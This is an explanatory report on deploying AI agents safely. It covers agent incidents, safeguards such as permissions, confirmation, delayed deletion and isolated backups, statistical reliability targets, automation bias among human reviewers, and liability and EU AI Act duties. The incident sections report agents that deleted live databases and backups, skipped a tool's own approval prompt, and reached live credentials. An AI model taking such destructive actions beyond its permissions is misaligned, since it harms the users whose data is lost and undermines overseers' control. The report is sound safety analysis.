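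The records contain little about other safeguards either. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard worked, and no record shows how much access the agent's tools had. Detailed accounts such as Grigorev's are therefore more useful for deciding what to change. The researchers disclose a conflict of interest, which is that their employer sells security products for agents. Counts from such companies are best used to find individual cases.

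Incident databases also need screening. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) drew 950 possible agent failures from two public databases and excluded 255 after checking the original reports, some because the subject wasn't a real agent.

Doubtful claims can also come to be treated as fact as others repeat them. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* described an allegation that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The allegation came from a Reddit post that was no longer online. By November, Cross (2026) was presenting the deletion as fact in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*.

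### What would have stopped each incident?

The measures in the table reduce the harm from an error that the model and any checks have failed to catch. The second column is a judgement based on the accounts above, since nobody has rerun the incidents with the safeguards in place.

| Measure | Where it would probably have helped | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | PocketOS, course platform | Work stops when the agent needs access it lacks |
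| Separate test and live systems | Replit | Someone has to move finished changes to the live system |
| Confirmation by a person | Replit, PocketOS | The agent waits for an answer |
| Staged changes that a person reviews together | Course platform | The agent waits once per batch |
| Delayed deletion with undo | PocketOS, course platform | Little, but deleted data takes up storage for longer |
| Backups the agent can't reach | All four, by speeding up recovery | Little for the agent, though copying and testing use resources |
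| Spending limits | None | Legitimate work stops at the limit |

### Permissions and separate systems

Permissions can make some errors, such as deleting a volume, impossible. An agent can disobey a written instruction, and the wording may leave gaps. The rule that the PocketOS agent later quoted banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so an agent could have followed the rule exactly and still deleted the data.

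PocketOS also shows that a separate test system isn't enough if the agent can find credentials for the live one. The two systems need different credentials, and those for the live system should be stored where the agent can't read them.

After the 2025 deletion, Replit separated its test and live databases. Its current documentation says the agent can't modify the live database and can read only a copy. That restriction would have stopped the command that deleted Lemkin's records. However, when a user publishes an app, changes the agent made to the structure of the test database also reach the live one. Replit flags any changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user who approves them without reading can still lose records.

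Tighter permissions slow the work more. Grigorev chose the strictest option and no longer lets his agents run any Terraform commands. He reads every plan and runs the commands himself. That is reasonable for a job he does occasionally, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that changes a system hundreds of times a day. Such an agent could keep permission to create resources and lose only permission to delete them.

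### Confirmation and delay

Having a person confirm an agent's actions takes far less time if the harness asks only about dangerous ones. Suppose one action in 10,000 would be disastrous, every disaster is a deletion, and deletions make up 1% of all actions. If a person spends ten seconds on each request, confirming every action takes about 28 hours for each disaster prevented. Confirming only deletions takes about 17 minutes. The person is also more likely to read 100 requests carefully than 10,000.

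A request for approval has to state what will actually happen. Grigorev saw the agent's announcement and agreed with it because he thought only duplicates would be deleted. The agent's command also included an option that skips Terraform's own request for approval. A list of the resources to be deleted, taken directly from Terraform, would have included the live database.

Crane adds that the agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself. He suggests asking the owner to type the volume's name or to approve the deletion by text message or email. Approval by email would be useless if the agent could read and answer the owner's email.

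Delaying deletions doesn't require anyone to make a decision in advance. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when they were deleted through its website, but it immediately carried out deletion commands sent directly by programs. It has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Crane contacted the company within ten minutes of the deletion, so with the delay he could easily have undone it. The rental firms would still have lost access until he did.

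Delays don't help if people notice the error too late, as when an agent deletes an archive that nobody opens for a year. A delay also has to come before anyone outside sees the result, since an agent can't take back an email that a customer has read. An airline could hold a cancelled seat for an hour before reselling it. The customer would have time to object, but the airline would lose an hour of selling time, which matters most just before departure.

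### Backups the agent can't reach

The agents' deletions did less damage than they might have because a usable copy survived somewhere. Cross reports that in November 2026 Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes when asked to renumber pages. The professor recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, which the agent couldn't reach. These cases don't show that deleted data can usually be recovered, and PocketOS and Grigorev both spent a day or more not knowing whether theirs could be.

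A backup is much less useful if one command can delete it together with the original. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform's control and has switched on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. An agent with enough access could still delete the protected data, but it would have to switch the protection off first.

Grigorev also tests his backups. Similar tests might have exposed the problem at the Swedish production company in time. AWS makes a backup at 2 a.m. every night. About an hour later, a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that the data is readable. The program then stops the new database and keeps it as a spare until the next night, so Grigorev pays mainly for storage.

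Even with nightly backups, an agent's mistake can erase most of a day's work. Grigorev's agent deleted the database at about 11 p.m., when the last scheduled backup was 21 hours old. More frequent backups reduce the loss but use more storage and computing. The same trade-off applies to choosing how often to check an agent's work.

Restoring a backup can cause damage by replacing newer data with older data. Replit therefore makes users type the word "restore" first, and keeps the current data in case they chose the wrong backup, according to its data recovery page.

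### Spending limits

None of these incidents involved runaway payments, but an agent that issues refunds could make them. A spending limit caps the total loss without identifying which payments are wrong. If an airline's agent can refund at most $5,000 an hour and staff review its work once a day, it can wrongly pay out at most $120,000 between reviews. Reviewing every two hours lowers that to $10,000.

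The payment system has to enforce the limit, since an agent that has misread its instructions may also misread a limit written in them. The limit will also block correct refunds when a storm grounds half the fleet. The airline could let staff raise it on such days, but they would first have to check that the storm caused the rise in refunds, not an error by the agent.

Limits on computing costs work the same way. Before the deletion, Lemkin had run up $607.70 in extra charges on Replit in three and a half days, on top of his $25-a-month plan. He was happy to pay because the work was going well, but an agent stuck in a loop can run up similar charges and produce nothing.

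## When is an agent reliable enough to deploy?

An agent can be reliable enough to deploy even though it sometimes fails. The decision depends on how often it fails, how much harm each kind of failure does, and whether the alternative, usually a person, would do better. Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries have long accepted that failures will happen and set a maximum rate for each kind, with lower limits for worse consequences.

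### Targets set by severity

US and European guidance for large passenger aircraft sorts failures by their worst likely effect and gives each class a limit:

| Worst likely effect | Maximum rate per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
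| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. PocketOS's system would have broken such a rule, because one command deleted both the live database and the backups stored with it.

IEC 61508, a standard for industrial control systems, also ties failure targets to consequences. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government from the researchers behind the Princeton reliability tests, recommends the standard as a model for agents. The submission estimates that agents working alone in critical infrastructure will probably need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, and says that no agent came close as of March 2026. An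 agent handling 10,000 refunds a month for an airline would get 120 wrong a year at 99.9% and about one at 99.999%.

The Princeton researchers would accept lower reliability from an agent if a person approves its work before it takes effect. They think an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably might be a useful assistant, but they would not let it work alone.

### What a claim of reliability has to include

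A claim that an agent is "99.9% reliable" means little by itself. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that such a claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

Their definition of failure covers how the agent works as well as its results. An agent that pays the right refund but exceeds its authority to do so has failed. They count an agent as successful if it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. Counting these handovers as successes can raise the reliability figure considerably. If an agent gets 90 refunds right, gets one wrong and hands over nine, an airline needs to know both that it is 99% reliable by this definition and that it completed only 90% of the work.

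The operating conditions include who will use the agent, what they will ask and which tools it will have. The airline might limit its claim to customers who write in English about their own bookings while the booking database is working normally. The claim would then not cover a travel agent who writes in Portuguese on behalf of a school group.

The evidence applies only to the configuration the airline tested. If the developer changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the refund policy, the airline should record the change and retest whatever it might affect, as Pan and colleagues recommend. Princeton researchers also recommend retesting at regular intervals, because companies update their models often and newer models are not always more reliable.

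Testing before launch can't cover everything, so the airline also has to monitor the agent in use. As with the incident lists, a count of failures is hard to interpret without a record of how much work the agent did. For example, Pan and colleagues analysed data on self-driving cars in California. Waymo's test cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high.

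Waymo's rate also seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than they would if the events were independent. Once the researchers allowed for this, they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change. An airline would face the same problem if its agent's errors came in groups, for example after storms.

### How many clean runs does it take?

If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. By the compounding formula, an agent with failure rate p has a chance of about exp(−pn) of completing n runs without a failure, and this chance is less than 5% when p is above about 3/n.

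| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at 10,000 refunds a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 25 years |

Most companies can't complete the tests in the lower rows, because the developer will probably replace the model first. If the agent fails once during a test, it needs about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

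An agent that only just meets the target will usually fail the test. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 300,000.

The runs also have to be independent, and the requests have to resemble real ones. If the airline tests 300 requests 100 times each, the 30,000 runs cover only 300 different requests. An agent that always fails on one request in 200 would have a 22% chance of passing, because the sample might not include any of the requests it fails on.

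Targeted testing needs fewer runs than random testing. Pan and colleagues recommend focusing on conditions where failures are likely or severe, such as faulty tools or misleading data, because random tests seldom include them. Suppose group bookings make up 1% of the airline's refunds. If the agent handles 3,000 test group bookings without an error, its failure rate on them is probably below 1 in 1,000. Group bookings would then add less than 1 in 100,000 to its overall failure rate. Random testing would need about 300,000 refunds to include that many group bookings.

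Engineers combine the failure rates of an aircraft's separate parts, so they can certify it without first flying it for three billion hours. If two parts fail independently, each about once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Pan and colleagues warn against combining agents' failure rates this way without evidence that the failures are independent, since agents running on the same model tend to fail together.

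### When a rare error costs more than a common one

Suppose an airline's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and gets 1% of them wrong. If each mistake costs $50 to fix, the mistakes cost $5,000 a month. Having staff review every refund, at $1.50 each, would cost $15,000. Even if the reviewers caught every mistake, the airline would save money by skipping the review.

Now suppose that once in 100,000 refunds, the agent pays a refund to every passenger on a long list instead of one customer, at a cost of $5 million. This error is 1,000 times rarer than the ordinary ones, but it adds $500,000 a month to the expected cost, which is 100 times as much. The table compares ways of dealing with both errors:

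| Arrangement | Ordinary errors | Rare error | Review | Expected monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $5,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $505,000 |
| Review that catches half of all errors | $2,500 | $250,000 | $15,000 | $267,500 |
| Review that catches all errors | $0 | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| A $5,000 limit on what one request can pay out | $5,000 | $500 | $0 | $5,500 |

The limit is the cheapest arrangement, although staff would have to handle the few legitimate refunds above $5,000.

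Pan and colleagues express risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They add that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, which makes the average hard to measure. If the airline examined 100 of its agent's errors, it would have about a 90% chance of finding only $50 errors, and would then estimate the total risk at about a hundredth of its true size. The agent also has a 30% chance of going a year without the $5 million error, so one such year would prove little.

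A company can calculate how often it can tolerate an error from the loss it will accept. If the airline will accept an expected loss of $1,000 a month from each kind of error, it can tolerate the $50 error once in 500 refunds but the $5 million error only once in 50 million. By the 3/n rule, showing that the agent meets the second target would take 150 million refunds without that error, or 1,250 years at the airline's current rate. The airline has to limit the damage from such an error or make it impossible, because testing can't show that it is rare enough.

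### People make mistakes too

People also make mistakes, and this is a common argument for deploying agents. The fair comparison is with the staff who would otherwise do the work. People failed some of the benchmark tasks described earlier, but we can't infer from those results how often an experienced refund clerk makes a mistake.

The airline could find out by giving its clerks and the agent the same sample of past requests. The graders shouldn't know which results came from the agent. They should also record the cost of each error, since the clerks might make more small mistakes and the agent a few very large ones.

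Even if an agent and human clerks have the same error rate, the risks can differ because a single agent does the work of many people. Suppose the airline changes a rule that affects 5% of its refunds, and every clerk or agent has a 1% chance of misreading it. Either way, the airline can expect five wrong refunds a month on average. With 50 clerks, there is a 39% chance that at least one misreads the rule, and each clerk who does will get about ten refunds wrong. With one agent, there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance that all 500 affected refunds are wrong.

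The agent's errors are easier to notice and correct, because 500 similar complaints are hard to miss and one change to the agent's instructions or tools can stop them all. But an agent can make 500 errors overnight, before any customer complains. Companies can reduce this risk by giving a new or updated agent only a small share of the work at first.

The same agent can treat customers unequally. Princeton University's submission mentions a New York City government chatbot that gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question. It also points out that an agent that approves the same refund in three out of five attempts exposes a company to legal claims.

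### Does a human reviewer solve the problem?

Having a person approve an agent's actions helps only if that person notices the errors. Bengio and colleagues describe automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them. Researchers had observed it in aviation long before language models existed.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired by a research vendor, approved or rejected a coding agent's commands in a test environment. Once in each session, the software showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

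Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 89% of them. The testers would have added little to it. According to the published counts, they caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. So the commands that the check missed were also harder for people to catch.

Anthropic published the study to support making the automated check its default. The testers were not protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. But real users approve 97% of such requests, and many have switched some of them off. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans. This higher rate may be partly because more of the plans are unsuitable, but users may also be more critical because plans come up less often and explain what the agent intends to do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes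 changes to live systems themselves.

Experts are also susceptible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
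|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers supplied the suggestions, so the experiment shows how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real system would mislead them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals with a similar result. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The paper also reports that AI explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

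Other studies have found less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that didn't find it all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Where experts doing their real tasks did show some bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's advice. That may explain part of Anthropic's result, but it doesn't easily explain the radiologists'.

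*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that helps prepare patients' visits to specialists, looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but we can't infer from it how often the doctors would have caught a mistake by the chatbot, because the researchers compared whole groups of notes and did not plant errors.

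Human review can therefore work well or very badly, depending on the people and the task. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that needs testing like any other, and lists heavy workloads, incomplete information and badly placed approval steps as reasons it can fail.

An airline can test its reviewers by planting errors. If the agent makes one mistake in 10,000 refunds and a reviewer checks 200 a day, the reviewer will see a real mistake about once every 50 working days. That is too rarely to keep the reviewer alert or to measure how many mistakes get through. Two planted errors a day would add 1% to the work, and after 100 of them the airline would know what share of errors the reviewer catches to within about ten percentage points. Software would have to remove the planted refunds before they were paid.

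The catch rate also affects the 3/n rule, because a clean run means only that the grader found no mistakes. If reviewers who caught 13.6% of errors found none in 30,000 refunds, the airline could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,360.

Making corrections easy may also help. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. For refunds, the airline could show the reviewer the fare, the insurance terms and the relevant rule next to the agent's decision, with buttons that make rejecting the decision as easy as approving it.

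### Who pays when an agent is wrong?

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a well-known decision on an automated system's mistake. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused.

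Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, which was C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

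Princeton University's submission slightly overstates the Air Canada case when it says the case established that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' outputs. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, and Air Canada might have had a defence in its contract terms but didn't produce them. The airline also gave no details of how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The chatbot only gave information, but it would be hard to argue that a company is less responsible for an agent that issues refunds itself.

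The tribunal required the company to take reasonable care to make sure that its statements were accurate and not misleading. That standard does not require a chatbot that never makes mistakes. Records showing that a company tested and monitored its agent and corrected errors promptly could help its defence, but a warning that the agent may be wrong might not be enough.

### What the EU AI Act requires

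The EU's AI Act sets more specific duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An airline's refund agent would probably not be classified as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that high-risk systems under the EU AI Act must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their lifecycle and be resilient to errors and faults. In the instructions for use, providers must state a system's accuracy and how they measured it. The Act therefore doesn't require zero errors, and Article 15 sets no maximum error rate.

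Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two qualified people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

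People who know about automation bias can still miss errors, so a warning might have done little to help the testers in Anthropic's study. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses too much on providers and doesn't adequately address a system's design and the setting where people use it, both of which can cause the bias. It also questions whether authorities can easily enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias.

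Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

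One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing reports that by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development. For now, companies have to decide for themselves what level of accuracy is appropriate and be able to justify it.
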